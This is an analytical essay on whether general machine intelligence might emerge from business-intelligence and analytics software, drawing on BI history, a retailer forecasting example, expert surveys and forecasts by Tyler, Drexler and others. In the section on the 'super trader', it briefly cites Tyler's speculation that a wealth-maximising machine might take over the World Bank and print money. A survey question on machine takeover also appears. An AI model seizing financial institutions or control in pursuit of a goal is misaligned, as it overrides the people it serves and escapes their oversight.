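# Could general machine intelligence grow out of business-intelligence systems?

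## What are business-intelligence systems, and what does the forecast claim?

Business intelligence (BI) is the software and practices that gather an organisation's data and turn it into reports, predictions and advice for decisions. Supermarkets use it to choose which coupons to print at the checkout, insurers to catch fraudulent claims, and telephone companies to work out why customers leave. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to do virtually all the cognitive tasks that people do, including unfamiliar ones. A few forecasters and entrepreneurs have expected AGI to develop out of BI software, or out of the firms that make their money from it. Hardly any of them named business intelligence in print. They more often wrote about analytics (analysing data to describe what happened, predict what will happen or recommend what to do), about finance and web search, or about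 specialised AI in general. These are different predictions, so evidence for one may do little to support another.

### From Luhn's documents to Dresner's umbrella

Hans Peter Luhn, a researcher at IBM, published "A Business Intelligence System" in October 1958. *The Real Pioneer of Business Intelligence (and BI 2.0)?* (Elliott, 2007) reprints the article in full. Luhn's system handles documents, not sales figures. A machine counts the words in each incoming document and treats the most frequent ones as significant. It scores every sentence by how many significant words it contains and how close together they are, then prints the top-scoring sentences as an abstract. It also uses the word counts to create a pattern for the document. Each "action point" (a person, department or division with work to do) has a profile in the same form, and the machine notifies the action point when a document's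 pattern matches its profile closely enough. If the recipient orders the full text, the machine adds the document's pattern to the profile. Older patterns gradually count for less, so the profile follows the recipient's interests.

Luhn left the rest to people. A librarian takes queries by telephone and asks the caller for the background needed for the search. The recipient decides what to read and what to do about it. Luhn took his definition of intelligence from Webster's dictionary, which described it as grasping how facts relate in such a way as to "guide action towards a desired goal". AI researchers later defined intelligence in much the same words, but in Luhn's design people set the goals and take the action.

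Modern BI descends only partly from this. According to the trade publication SupplyChainBrain, the computerised quantitative modelling of the 1960s influenced today's tools more than Luhn's article did. That modelling led to decision-support systems, software that helps a person choose among options but leaves the choice to them. In *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, Power treats Michael Scott Morton's doctoral research at Harvard as the turning point. In 1966 Scott Morton had marketing and production managers plan the manufacture of laundry equipment together, using a screen, a light pen and a computer model. The term dates from 1971, when Scott Morton and Gorry proposed it for systems that support decisions with no fully set procedure. One historian Power cites traces the BI industry to a project Procter & Gamble began in 1985 to link its sales information to data from shop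 scanners.

The analyst Howard Dresner gave all this the name "business intelligence" in 1989. Power (2016), in *Who originated the term Business Intelligence (BI)?*, quotes his definition of it as "concepts and methods to improve business decision making by using fact-based support systems". Sources disagree about where he came up with the name. IT World Canada says it was at the research company Gartner, while Monash (2007), in *Disputed history of the term Business Intelligence*, reports Dresner's own statement that he and his colleagues coined it earlier, at the computer maker DEC. A commenter on Monash's post pointed to at least 162 indexed articles that used the phrase before 1989, so it is probably safer to say that Dresner popularised the term than that he coined it.

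*The necessities for building a model to evaluate Business Intelligence projects* (Farrokhi and Pokorádi, 2012) collects definitions of business intelligence (BI) that range from a management philosophy to a decision-support system that mainly queries historical data and prints periodic summaries. Someone who predicts that BI will become intelligent could mean almost anything in that range.

### One retailer's sales table, layer by layer

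Suppose a chain of forty shops sells household goods in the north of England. Its tills produce a table, of which three rows might look like this:

| Date | City | Product | Units | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Leeds | Fan heater | 3 | £120 |
| 3 November | Leeds | Kettle | 5 | £150 |
| 3 November | York | HTR-FAN | 1 | £40 |

The lowest layer is the data warehouse, where the firm keeps data for analysis, separate from the databases that run the tills. *Next Generation Business Intelligence and Analytics* (Vo, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual process, in which software extracts the day's transactions, converts them to a common format and loads them into the warehouse. According to Power, Wal-Mart's warehouse already held more than 5 terabytes in 1995 and more than 24 in 1997.

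The retailer's York till uses an old product code, HTR-FAN. The software can replace it with "Fan heater" in every row once somebody has established that they are the same product. Somebody must also decide whether a returned heater cancels the original sale or counts as a negative sale on the day it comes back. *Big Data and Business Intelligence* (2015) makes a similar point about web data, whose gaps and errors tend to grow when firms merge several sources.

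Reporting comes next. *An Overview of Business Intelligence Technology*, a 2011 review article, explains the model behind most of it. Numbers such as units and amount are called "measures", and categories such as product, city and date are called "dimensions". The software can total any measure along any dimension, so a manager can compare sales by region with last year's, then "drill down" from region to city to week. For example, a report might show that heater sales in Leeds were 18% lower than last November, with the whole drop in two weeks. The manager would have to telephone the shop to learn that a late delivery had left the shelf empty, because the table records only the heaters sold and not the customers who left without one.

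Data-mining software searches for patterns, such as products that sell together or customers who behave alike, without anyone specifying the comparison in advance. The retailer needs one more column for this, a loyalty-card number, which links some sales to individual people. An online shop has far more data because, as *Big Data and Business Intelligence* notes, it can also record what each visitor looked at and how special offers influenced them. The software might find that heater buyers come back for draught excluders four times as often as other customers. An analyst then has to judge whether they buy both because their houses are cold, which will still be true next year, or because of a joint promotion that has ended.

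To make a forecast, an analyst picks a column to predict, here the heaters sold in each city each winter, and the columns to predict it from, such as price, earlier sales and temperature. The software fits a formula to past winters, leaving out the latest one. The analyst checks the formula's forecast against that winter and, if the errors are tolerable, uses the formula for the next one. Suppose it predicts 400 heaters for Leeds, with a standard deviation of 80. That forecast depends on what people did or failed to do with the data at earlier stages. Unless someone has marked the two weeks when the shelf was empty, the software treats them as weeks when nobody wanted a heater. The forecast also can't account for a rival about to open across the street, because no column records it.

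The top layer, recommendation, is decades old. Power summarises a field study of 56 decision-support systems, which Steven Alter sorted into seven types in 1980. They ranged from "file drawer" systems, which only fetch data, to optimisation models, which compute the best action under given constraints, and suggestion models, which work out a specific decision for a well-understood task. The retailer's system could recommend an order size with a short calculation. Suppose a heater costs £25 and sells for £40, or £20 if it is left over in spring. An extra heater then earns £15 if it sells at full price and loses £5 if it does not. If *p* is the chance that it sells at full price, ordering it raises expected profit when 15*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above one quarter. The retailer should therefore order the quantity that demand has a 75% chance of not exceeding, which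 is about 454 heaters if the forecast errors follow a normal distribution.

The software can do that arithmetic for every product and shop overnight. A person enters the three prices it uses and decides that it should maximise profit on this one order, so the calculation leaves out the future sales lost when a customer finds no heater and never comes back. A buyer then signs the order or overrules it. Farrokhi and Pokorádi argue that a BI system succeeds only if people act on its recommendations, and they cite a survey of user companies in which just 24% of BI projects counted as very successful.

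Later products changed how fast analysis happens and who can do it more than they changed the layers. What Vo and colleagues call "operational" BI shortens the delay between an event and its analysis to near real time, and "self-service" BI lets staff write their own queries without the IT department. Newer products put a language model behind the query box, so the machine also does some of the analyst's work.

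### What "general" has to mean

The heater forecast is a clear example of narrow AI, a system built for one task or field that cannot apply its skill to others. The method of fitting a formula to past rows is general in the sense that it works for hospital admissions as well as for heaters, but the formula fitted to heater data is useless for hospitals. An analyst has to find the hospital's table, choose the columns and fit a new formula, so it is the analyst who has the ability to move from one problem to the other.

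The most convenient standard for general, as opposed to narrow, machine intelligence comes from a poll at an Oxford conference in January 2011. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked participants about a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", expressly including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This threshold is so high that a system that ran the retailer's whole planning department without help would still fall short if it could not also design an experiment or calm an angry customer.

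Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, defines intelligence more loosely as "achieving complex goals in complex environments" (*The Hidden Pattern*, 2006, quoted in Legg and Hutter, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, 2007). His later paper *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) turns this definition into a measurable quantity, using a probability distribution ν over environments and another, γ, over goals. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is its expected performance on goals drawn from γ in environments drawn from ν, over the period natural to each goal. An "efficient" variant also adjusts for the computation the agent uses.

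The score then depends on ν and γ. A good ordering program scores very well if they cover only retailers' stock problems, though nobody would call it a mind, and close to nothing if they cover the range of situations that people deal with. The measure also comes in degrees, which the Oxford definition does not. When a program moves from heaters to all household goods, a forecaster using Goertzel's measure can therefore count it as progress, while a critic using the Oxford definition can call the program as narrow as before, and both would be right by their own definitions. The Oxford threshold is the better test of whether BI leads to AGI, because a system cannot pass it just by being tested on a favourable set of problems.

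### Three versions of the forecast

In the broadening version, an analytics system becomes general through step-by-step improvements for its own task. The retailer, for example, wants better heater forecasts, so its programmers add weather, then news, then some model of why people buy things, and at some point the system represents enough of the world to do unrelated work. For this version to come true, the generality has to develop within the analytics product through improvements made for the sake of better analysis, and the result has to pass the Oxford test on tasks that nobody built it for. A BI product that gains a general skill because its maker bought a language model from another company does not count, because the language model was already general.

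In the integrated-design version, somebody sets out to design a general mind, then builds and funds it as a BI product. Webmind, which was sold as BI, was an attempt of this kind. This version requires that the design turn out to be general and that customers for data analysis fund it until it does. A company with a sound design can still go bankrupt, which would refute only its business plan. A company can also prosper by selling an ordinary forecasting tool while the general mind stays in the laboratory, so good sales alone are weak evidence for this version.

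The sponsorship version makes the weakest claim about the software. It holds that firms living from data analysis will supply the money, computers and staff for general intelligence, which need not contain any BI code. It would be confirmed if the first systems to pass the Oxford test owed most of their funding and computing to income from analysing data. The claim is too easy to satisfy, however, if every firm that *uses* analytics counts as a sponsor. *An Overview of Business Intelligence Technology* found it difficult in 2011 to name a successful enterprise that made no use of BI, so any AGI that any company pays for would fit the forecast. The claim is informative only if it is limited to firms whose main income comes from data analysis, and even then it matters whether one means sellers of BI software, search companies or investment funds.

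The Oxford poll shows how easily the versions can be confused. Sandberg and Bostrom asked what type of organisation was most likely to build human-level machine intelligence first. Respondents gave most of the probability to industry, academia and the military, but the answers under "other" included the finance industry and an accidental product of a narrow AI project. The "accident" answer is close to the broadening version, though it could refer to any narrow project, whether a chess program or a sales forecaster. The finance answer names a type of organisation but no design, so it fits the sponsorship version best. Neither answer mentions business intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many of the 35 respondents gave either answer, and they advise taking the informal survey "with a large grain of salt".

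## Who has forecast this route, and how much support has it had?

The closest thing to a published forecast of this route is Tim Tyler's *Superintelligence*, an undated video talk on his website, though it does not mention business intelligence. Tyler asks which "driving problem" will lead people to build superintelligent machines, meaning the practical problem whose solution pays for an invention's development. The invention's main use may later be something else, as when work on the nuclear bomb led to nuclear power. He thinks a company is more likely than a government to build a superintelligent machine first, because companies have done most of the IT industry's development and he finds it difficult to imagine one arising in a government department. He considers search companies the most likely, followed "probably" by stock-market traders and "perhaps after that" by conglomerates.

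He hedges all of this, saying that little is certain except that the builder will need powerful computers and a large research budget. He considers the US National Security Agency well placed in some respects but has trouble imagining its budget request for a superintelligent agent. He gives no probabilities, so it is unclear how far ahead of traders he ranks search companies.

Sellers of BI software do not appear in the ranking. Conglomerates typically buy it, but they earn their money from whatever they make and sell. Of the groups ranked, only search companies and traders make their money by analysing data. The ranking therefore fits the sponsorship version for search and finance, but it does not show whether the resulting machine would contain any analytics code. Tyler was not alone in favouring Google, which did go on to become a leading AI developer. *I know when the Singularity will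 occur*, a LessWrong post, also rated "Google wins" as more likely than a win by any other single candidate, though the favourite among many candidates can still be unlikely to win.

### The super trader

*The Awakening Marketplace*, an essay on Tyler's website, describes a "super librarian" that grows out of a search company, a "super security" machine that a government builds in secret, and a "super trader" that emerges from the stock market itself. In Tyler's account, human traders and trading programs are together solving the problem of how to allocate the world's financial resources. Programs can already handle the easier trades, and as they improve they take over more of the work, until an AI spread across many countries is solving most of the problem. As evidence that someone would pay for this, Tyler cites James Simons, who earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005 and $2.8 billion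 in 2007, essentially by using computers to trade. Tyler calls the outcome "fairly probable".

This is close to the broadening version, since every step makes the software better at trading and nobody has to set out to build a general mind. But it is a forecast about finance, and applying it to BI would be risky. In the earlier retailer example, the software recommends an order for heaters and a buyer signs it or overrules it. A trading program can place the order itself, so its makers are under more pressure to replace the buyer's judgement with code. The thing that becomes intelligent is also different, because Tyler has in mind a network of competing agents. Each agent could stay narrow while the market as a whole allocates money very well, and it isn't obvious that such a market could pass the Oxford test.

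Tyler himself sees two difficulties. The first is that a self-improving machine has to be good at programming, so perhaps a "super-programmer" belongs on the list. He decides that programming is an implementation detail, because the programs still need some application. The second is that money is an inaccurate proxy for what people want, and a machine that cared only about wealth might take over the World Bank and print dollar bills.

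Other writers have used the phrase "financial singularity" for a broadly similar future. O'Reilly's *Financial Singularity*, a chapter of the book *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, traces the phrase back at least to a 2015 blog post by Shiller and considers paths to an "artificial financial intelligence". The World Economic Forum's *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?* (2015) is much more doubtful. It argues that prices in a financial singularity would reflect the best possible projections of profits, technology and population, but that real investors hardly ever talk in such terms. It points to that year's plunge in Chinese share prices and press accounts of people trading on hunch and superstition.

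This is good evidence that the market had not become intelligent by 2015. It is weaker evidence that it never will, because any program that can predict superstitious traders can profit from them. An artificial financial intelligence could also outperform every fund manager without being general enough to run a laboratory.

A LessWrong discussion called *ai origin question* is closer to everyday BI. The opening post lists eight ways AGI might come about without anyone smart working on safety, including a better version of Siri, a program that writes Google text ads, and a program that searches huge amounts of data for threats to national security. Another is a program to play the stock market "or otherwise maximize some numerical measure of profit", which would cover the retailer's ordering system.

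The first person to reply argues that anyone who knew enough to make such programs generally intelligent by mistake would know enough to do it on purpose, so AGI is more likely to come from deliberate work. The original poster asks how people got that knowledge, and whether nobody used it to make "tons of money" before it was enough for AGI. The disagreement seems to depend on whether developers can recognise the last step before they take it. If they can, somebody will take it deliberately, and the analytics firm's only special advantage is money. Otherwise, people improving profitable software are as likely as anyone to take it by accident.

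Another commenter thinks the profit-seeking program has the greatest incentive to be general, because companies of every kind sell shares. That program has to judge, for instance, whether a firm's claims about nanotechnology are realistic, while an ad-writing program only has to make nanotechnology sound interesting. The commenter finds the national-security program too narrow, and adds that an incentive to be general doesn't mean the problem has been solved. A retailer's BI system is probably too narrow as well, since it needs to know a great deal about heaters and very little about nanotechnology.

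### What the surveys asked

Of the surveys discussed here, only the 2011 poll at Oxford recorded anything like these expectations, and only because respondents wrote it in. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. The form had boxes for industry, academia, military or government, small independent groups or individuals, and open-source projects, plus a space for "other". The answers written under "other" included a narrow-AI accident, the finance industry and "environmental bacterial". Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant difference between the answers for industry, academia and the military.

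A respondent who expected AGI to come from a BI company would probably have put the probability under "industry", along with everyone who expected it from a computer maker's research laboratory. So we can't tell from the poll how much support the route had, even by counting the two write-ins.

Another question on the same form is more informative. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for any milestone after which human-level machine intelligence would follow within five years. Answers included a brain emulation of a monkey, a toddler-level AI, a win in an Oxford Union-style debate and an AI that does AI research as well as a person. Nobody suggested a success in trading, sales forecasting or business decisions. Respondents could write whatever they liked, so the absence of business analysis from their answers probably reflects what they thought. But there were very few respondents, and the organisers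 describe them as self-selected, with some from visiting groups whose views were presumably correlated. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the results have "limited reliability and validity".

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington for people trying to build general intelligence deliberately. The paper sets aside the narrow AI systems already used for trading and fraud detection, describing them as "great as far as they go". The survey's list of technical approaches included neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, large stores of hand-entered knowledge and a design combining several methods, but not analytics. The omission can't have been due to ignorance of the idea, because Ben Goertzel had earlier run Webmind, the company that sold its would-be general mind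 as BI.

Probability theory attracted the most support of any single technique, though only from a few experts. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal article on the same survey, reports that a majority preferred an integrative approach to one centred on a particular technique. This mildly supports the design half of the integrated-design version, but has no bearing on the commercial half, the claim that buyers of data analysis will pay for such a design until it works.

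The survey's answers about funding give less support to the sponsorship version. Participants thought an extra $100 billion a year would bring AGI only a few years sooner. Several thought it would slow the work down, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. If they were right, it hardly matters whether search companies or hedge funds have the most money. These results are somewhat unclear because a typo on the form sometimes changed the $100 billion to $1 billion, as AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes.

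AI Impacts also suspects that the conference attracted people who were optimistic about how soon AGI would come. Another bias seems more important here, because people who attend a conference on building AGI deliberately have more or less already decided that it won't develop from a business system such as a fraud detector.

The largest of these surveys, and the one with the longest list of approaches, is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that can carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational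 neuroscience, both with 42.0%. Artificial neural networks had 39.6% and faster computing hardware 37.3%.

The options did not include analytics, business intelligence or decision support. The closest was "large-scale datasets", which 35.5% ticked. A supporter of the sponsorship version might see some support in that figure and the one for hardware, because search companies and trading firms had plenty of data and hardware. But respondents in 2013 could have been thinking of photographs or web pages just as easily as sales records, and could have expected a university to use them.

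The exact percentages deserve little weight. Bayesian nets, a technique for reasoning with probabilities, came last with 2.6%, although probability theory had been the most popular single technique at AGI-09. The two are different but closely related, so the gap suggests that the answers depend a good deal on the wording and on who is answering. Müller and Bostrom describe their list as an eclectic mix whose particular options "are not of much significance".

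None of these three surveys offered analytics as an option. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* lists several others, and at least two of those probably didn't offer it either. In 2007, Bruce Klein asked 888 people a single question, which was when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, and by Müller and Bostrom's account he asked about timing, the risk of a machine takeover, links with brain research, and "significant industrial spin-off". That last item is about industry benefiting from machine intelligence, not producing it.

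BI forecasts may also seem scarcer than they are because of where people have looked for them. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection of 65 came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with different social networks, such as the machine-learning community, would have found different forecasts. The same could be true of searchers with contacts in the BI trade, whose members had little reason to post their expectations on futurist mailing lists.

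### Forecasts from the business side

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement over expert systems in the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow programs. Companies were buying these systems to capture how a human specialist makes decisions in a narrow field. One of them, R1, configured orders at the computer maker DEC and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year. This would have been a natural time for business people to predict that their software would turn into a general mind, but the collection Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. All three were extrapolated from trends in computer power and had little to do with expert systems.

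He does quote a 1984 article in *Fortune* about an "information fusion" system that enthusiasts were promising, which the journalist thought was "years and years away". It would gather and analyse information from many sources, then offer conclusions and advice, which is close to a definition of BI. An earlier article by the same journalist warned of the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that they are on the way to an intelligent one. Those who tried the next step usually found that the number of possibilities to consider grew too fast for any affordable computer. The warning applies directly to the broadening version, though those failures show only that the methods of that time did not scale up.

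In most of the more recent business writing that mentions general AI and analytics together, general AI comes to business software from somewhere else. McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* (2020) describes analytics as one of several technologies that can help people make better decisions until AGI arrives. It lists sensory perception, fine motor skills, common sense and social engagement among the things AGI still needs, and identifies robots and self-driving cars, not company records, as sources of new training data. It advises executives to consider investing in technology firms with ambitious AI projects, and suggests that today's automation programmes "can smooth the transition to AGI". On this view, well-organised data helps a company prepare for general AI that others develop.

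TechTarget's *Artificial general intelligence in business holds promise*, an undated trade article, also presents general intelligence as something that would improve analytics. It anticipates "AGI-enabled predictive analytics" that spots trends early, recommends specific decisions and goes beyond the questions that managers think to ask. Current analytics tools, by contrast, handle only a small set of decision-support needs. The article does not suggest that better analytics would produce general intelligence.

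Only AI Time Journal's *Anticipating AI, Data Analytics, and IoT Convergence* comes close to predicting that general AI will grow out of business software. The article, which promotes research by the market-research firm Mind Commerce, describes general AI as an evolution of today's separate, purpose-built systems. Algorithms from different suppliers would communicate, which would let them analyse information across companies and industries. The article names SAS, a long-established seller of analytics software, as a firm working on more generalised products.

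The article uses "general" for AI that is generally available and useful across many applications, and it offers Gmail as a step in that direction. A forecasting service that any company could rent would count as general in this sense, even if somebody had to fit a new formula for each customer. The Oxford definition uses the word differently, so the article isn't a real example of the broadening version. Mind Commerce also expected the AGI market to exceed $50 billion by 2023. Nobody was selling a machine that could do virtually all human cognitive work that year, so the figure makes sense only as a forecast of spending on ordinary AI labeled AGI.

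Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and owns the BI product Tableau, has recently used the word "general" for a goal narrower than AGI. Its chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, coined the term "enterprise general intelligence" for practical and trustworthy AI agents, programs that carry out business tasks with some independence. In AIM Research's *Jagged Intelligence Is What's Wrong With Enterprise AI According to Salesforce*, Savarese stresses that the company is not pursuing AGI. He complains that language models can write sophisticated poetry but still stumble over tasks that a business needs done reliably every time, and enterprise general intelligence therefore puts more emphasis on consistency. Elsewhere Salesforce calls AGI a "far-off promise" but claims that some of its principles, such as reasoning and autonomy, are already taking root in companies.

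Salesforce's disclaimer of AGI carries some weight, because a software vendor has an obvious motive to exaggerate what its products might become. It may not carry much, because a company that doesn't build the leading models also has a motive to tell customers that reliability matters more. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, appears to expect the general capabilities to come from model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CX Today's *Salesforce Reframes AI Model Competition Around Enterprise Work and Agents*, he accepts that these companies could become the platforms on which other firms' applications run. Salesforce does not plan to compete with them on models, but hopes to sell what they do not yet provide to large companies, such as trusted context, security and controlled workflows.

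## Why might analytics software grow into general intelligence?

Tyler makes the fullest case for this route in *On General Machine Intelligence Strategies*, another of his video talks. He expects the first superintelligent machine to come out of application-driven work on a narrow problem, like that of search companies, traders and security agencies. People who set out to build a general mind often call such projects "narrow". Tyler considers the term rather derogatory and thinks these projects are the most likely to succeed. Some of his reasons apply to almost any profitable software, while others fit business intelligence more closely.

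### Tyler's reasons for starting narrow

Narrow projects make money, so they get more staff, larger research budgets and earlier access to good hardware. In his talk on driving problems, Tyler estimates that researchers with supercomputers have about a ten-year head start on researchers with desktops. If general intelligence needs a lot of computing power, a rich firm has a decade to try ideas that poorer rivals can't test.

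But the money helps only if the firm spends it on work that leads toward general intelligence. A retailer that profits from better heater forecasts will buy only enough computing power to forecast heaters. The argument also applies to any profitable software that needs large computers, such as online games, so BI is a more likely route only if its customers pay more or its calculations need more computing power.

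Tyler also wants a driving problem with a short cycle of building and testing. Robots are slow to test because they move in the real world, and a program that acts over the internet has to wait for the network. He prefers a self-contained artificial world such as the game of go, which a program can play at full speed inside one computer.

BI software is fairly quick to test as long as it only forecasts. A programmer who changes the formula for forecasting heater sales can test it on ten past winters in a few seconds. Testing a decision takes much longer. The old records show how many heaters people bought at £40 but not how many they would have bought at £35, so the retailer has to cut the price and wait. A go program can just play the other move, which makes games a better driving problem than BI in this respect. Even fast testing speeds progress only on what the test measures, which for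 the retailer is the error in a sales forecast.

Another of Tyler's reasons is that human labour is cheap. He says computers have spread by using their enormous memories, high reliability and fast serial calculation to do what brains do badly, while remaining "appalling" at the pattern recognition that people find easy. People cannot undercut a search engine because they cannot do its job. BI fits this description well, since no team of clerks could total every product's sales by shop, city and week overnight.

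But this seems to be an argument against generality. A machine can't pass the Oxford test without common sense and social skills, and the retailer already gets these cheaply from its staff. If the software is profitable because it leaves such work to people, the firm has little reason to add these abilities. The premise is also dated. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes AI models that can reason at PhD level on hard problems but still make embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. Such models compete with people in areas where Tyler thought the human brain was safe from competition.

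Tyler's last reason is an analogy with a wedge, whose tip has to be narrow to get in and whose "breadth comes later". But a wedge gets wider because somebody made it that shape, while software gets wider only if each new ability is worth its cost. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses an opposing analogy. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. Abilities that a program doesn't need for its task use up computing power, so developers who care about cost will end up excluding them. The wedge probably describes companies better than programs. A firm that sells forecasting can add fraud detection the following year, but usually as a separate program.

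Tyler himself concludes that the most profitable paths seem to lead least directly to superintelligence. He argues that a machine isn't superintelligent until it designs machines better than people do, so perhaps researchers should work on that ability directly. This work resembles writing compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's instructions into machine code, and he thinks such products are extremely hard to sell. He calls trading and go "mostly distractions" by comparison.

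He still expects money to strongly influence where superintelligence originates, with the other considerations affecting the details of its development. This is a reasonable defence of the sponsorship version, but it supports the broadening version much less, because the decisive work could be something other than trading or sales analysis. The conflict would also disappear if programs that write programs became easy to sell, but then the money would not have to go through analytics at all.

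### Does good prediction require broad knowledge?

A better argument for the broadening version is that some seemingly narrow tasks require broad knowledge. Tyler claims that excelling at search, trading or surveillance takes "considerable breadth of intelligence". He doesn't explain why in any detail, but there is no obvious limit to the facts that might be useful in such tasks. A trading program that could interpret a report of a flooded mine could buy copper before the price rose. The retailer's software would forecast heater sales better if it took account of an upcoming rise in gas bills, or of a television programme that had just linked fan heaters to house fires.

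This supports BI more specifically than Tyler's point about money does. It applies to software that predicts what people will do, such as software for sales forecasting, insurance, advertising and trading, but not to payroll or mapping software.

Drexler provides some evidence for this from machine translation. A translator as good as a skilled human would have to know about people's motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects, so developers have strong incentives to put more knowledge of the world into their systems. He describes a Google network trained on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers), no more than a model for one pair, yet performed "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network, whatever the language. The network had learned something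 like a representation of meaning because that helped it to translate.

Drexler draws a different lesson from this. However much chemistry a translation system has learned, it only translates text and doesn't plan experiments. Similarly, a forecasting system that had learned how the gas market works would still output only a predicted number of heaters.

The broadening version depends on how easily the software's knowledge could be put to other uses. If the retailer's software really understands why higher gas bills make people buy electric heaters, a developer might need only a little extra work to make it advise a hospital on its energy costs, and most of the work of making it general would be done. But the software might have learned only that heater sales rise when the words "gas" and "bills" appear together in headlines, which would not help the hospital. A firm that is paid for accurate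 forecasts has no reason to prefer real understanding if this correlation works nearly as well. Translation is a harder test of understanding than sales forecasting, because almost any fact can matter to the meaning of some sentence.

### Where a profit-seeking firm would stop

Suppose the retailer orders stock every week for all its products and shops. If it forecast average sales each week and ignored every cause of variation, wrong orders would cost it £1 million a year (an invented figure) in leftover stock and missed sales. Under the ordering rule in the earlier heater example, the expected loss is proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast error. If the software accounts for a share *s* of the variance in sales, the remaining loss is £1 million × √(1 − *s*).

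Suppose also that the causes are independent, so their shares add up, and that the firm includes them in its model one at a time. The amounts below are rounded to the nearest £1,000.

| Cause added | Share of variance | Loss remaining | Yearly saving | Yearly cost of modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 50% | £707,000 | £293,000 | £5,000 |
| Price | 20% | £548,000 | £159,000 | £20,000 |
| Weather | 12% | £424,000 | £123,000 | £30,000 |
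| Rivals | 8% | £316,000 | £108,000 | £90,000 |
| News | 4% | £245,000 | £71,000 | £400,000 |

The other 6% is chance, which no model can predict. The firm would stop after modelling seasons, prices, temperatures and competing shops, because a program that could interpret the news would cost £400,000 a year and save £71,000.

The retailer stops because the cost rises much faster than the value, not because of diminishing returns. Each percentage point of variance that the news explains is worth about three times as much as a point explained by the season, because removing an error matters more when few others are left. Modelling the news first would have saved the retailer only about £20,000. So a firm with an excellent forecast has more to gain from broader knowledge than a firm with a poor one, which supports the argument from breadth.

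"News" also covers hundreds of small causes, from rail strikes to a celebrity's choice of kettle. It would never pay to write a separate program for each, but one program that could understand any article would handle them all. This is probably the best economic reason for a forecaster to become general. But together these causes are worth only £71,000 a year to this retailer, or less if they overlap with causes counted elsewhere, as when newspapers report a rival's sale.

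The size of the business matters too. The news program would be worth building for a chain with the same pattern of sales but losses of more than about £5.6 million. A BI vendor with a hundred customers like this retailer could share the cost among them, and together they would save about £7.1 million a year. A large trading firm might go further. But even these firms would be paying for better predictions, and once the program understood everything in the news that affects sales, teaching it to calm an angry customer would not improve the forecast.

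The answer changes if the retailer can buy general ability from someone else. Suppose it can rent a language model for £40,000 a year, including the work of connecting it to the sales data. The model reads the news well enough to save the £71,000, so it is worth renting. It can also read rivals' websites and advertisements, so the retailer can scrap its own £90,000 program for tracking them. Renting the model therefore reduces the combined cost of losses and software from £406,000 to £285,000 a year.

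The product as a whole can now do more, but the part that the retailer built has become narrower. Drexler describes a similar effect in trained systems. If a system has access to an efficient outside resource during training, and developers push it to use fewer resources of its own, it won't develop the same ability itself. He suggests this as a way to keep complicated systems understandable. The effect counts against the broadening version, because cheap rental removes the pressure on an analytics firm to develop its own general abilities.

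Renting wouldn't eliminate the narrow parts either. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most advanced general models are too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are "good enough". They add that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even if the advanced ones get cheaper. The retailer would have no reason to replace its £5,000 seasonal formula.

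### General intelligence from joined parts

Several writers think general intelligence could come from a collection of narrower systems rather than a single program. Simon (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an article for the trade publication RTInsights, expects companies to rush individual improvements to market, such as a voice assistant's better understanding or a car's better vision, because each is worth money on its own. Simon thinks this may delay AGI, but that products built on "a common underlying data structure" could interact and gradually form a more general intelligence.

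He also gives the main objection to joining existing products. Narrow applications don't store information in a generalised form, so one can't use what another has learned. Connecting a language program to an image program does not combine them the way a child combines hearing and sight. Simon's common data structure is meant to solve this, but he runs an AI company and develops research software for AGI, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it would.

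A data warehouse is a common data structure of a kind, but it holds the records that BI programs learn from, not what they have learned. The retailer's ordering, pricing and fraud-detection programs can all read the same tables and use the same product codes. The ordering program's formula may capture that heater sales double in a cold snap, but the fraud program can't use that formula, so it may treat a sudden rush of heater purchases as suspicious.

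Drexler's proposal, "comprehensive AI services", relies less on shared knowledge. It consists of a large set of task-specific systems and others that coordinate them. He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering part of that space. Software could find a suitable service by turning the request into a list of numbers and looking for the service with the closest list. Drexler notes that the online retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products, at a scale of billions of items and customers. This part of the design is fairly close to ordinary commercial analytics.

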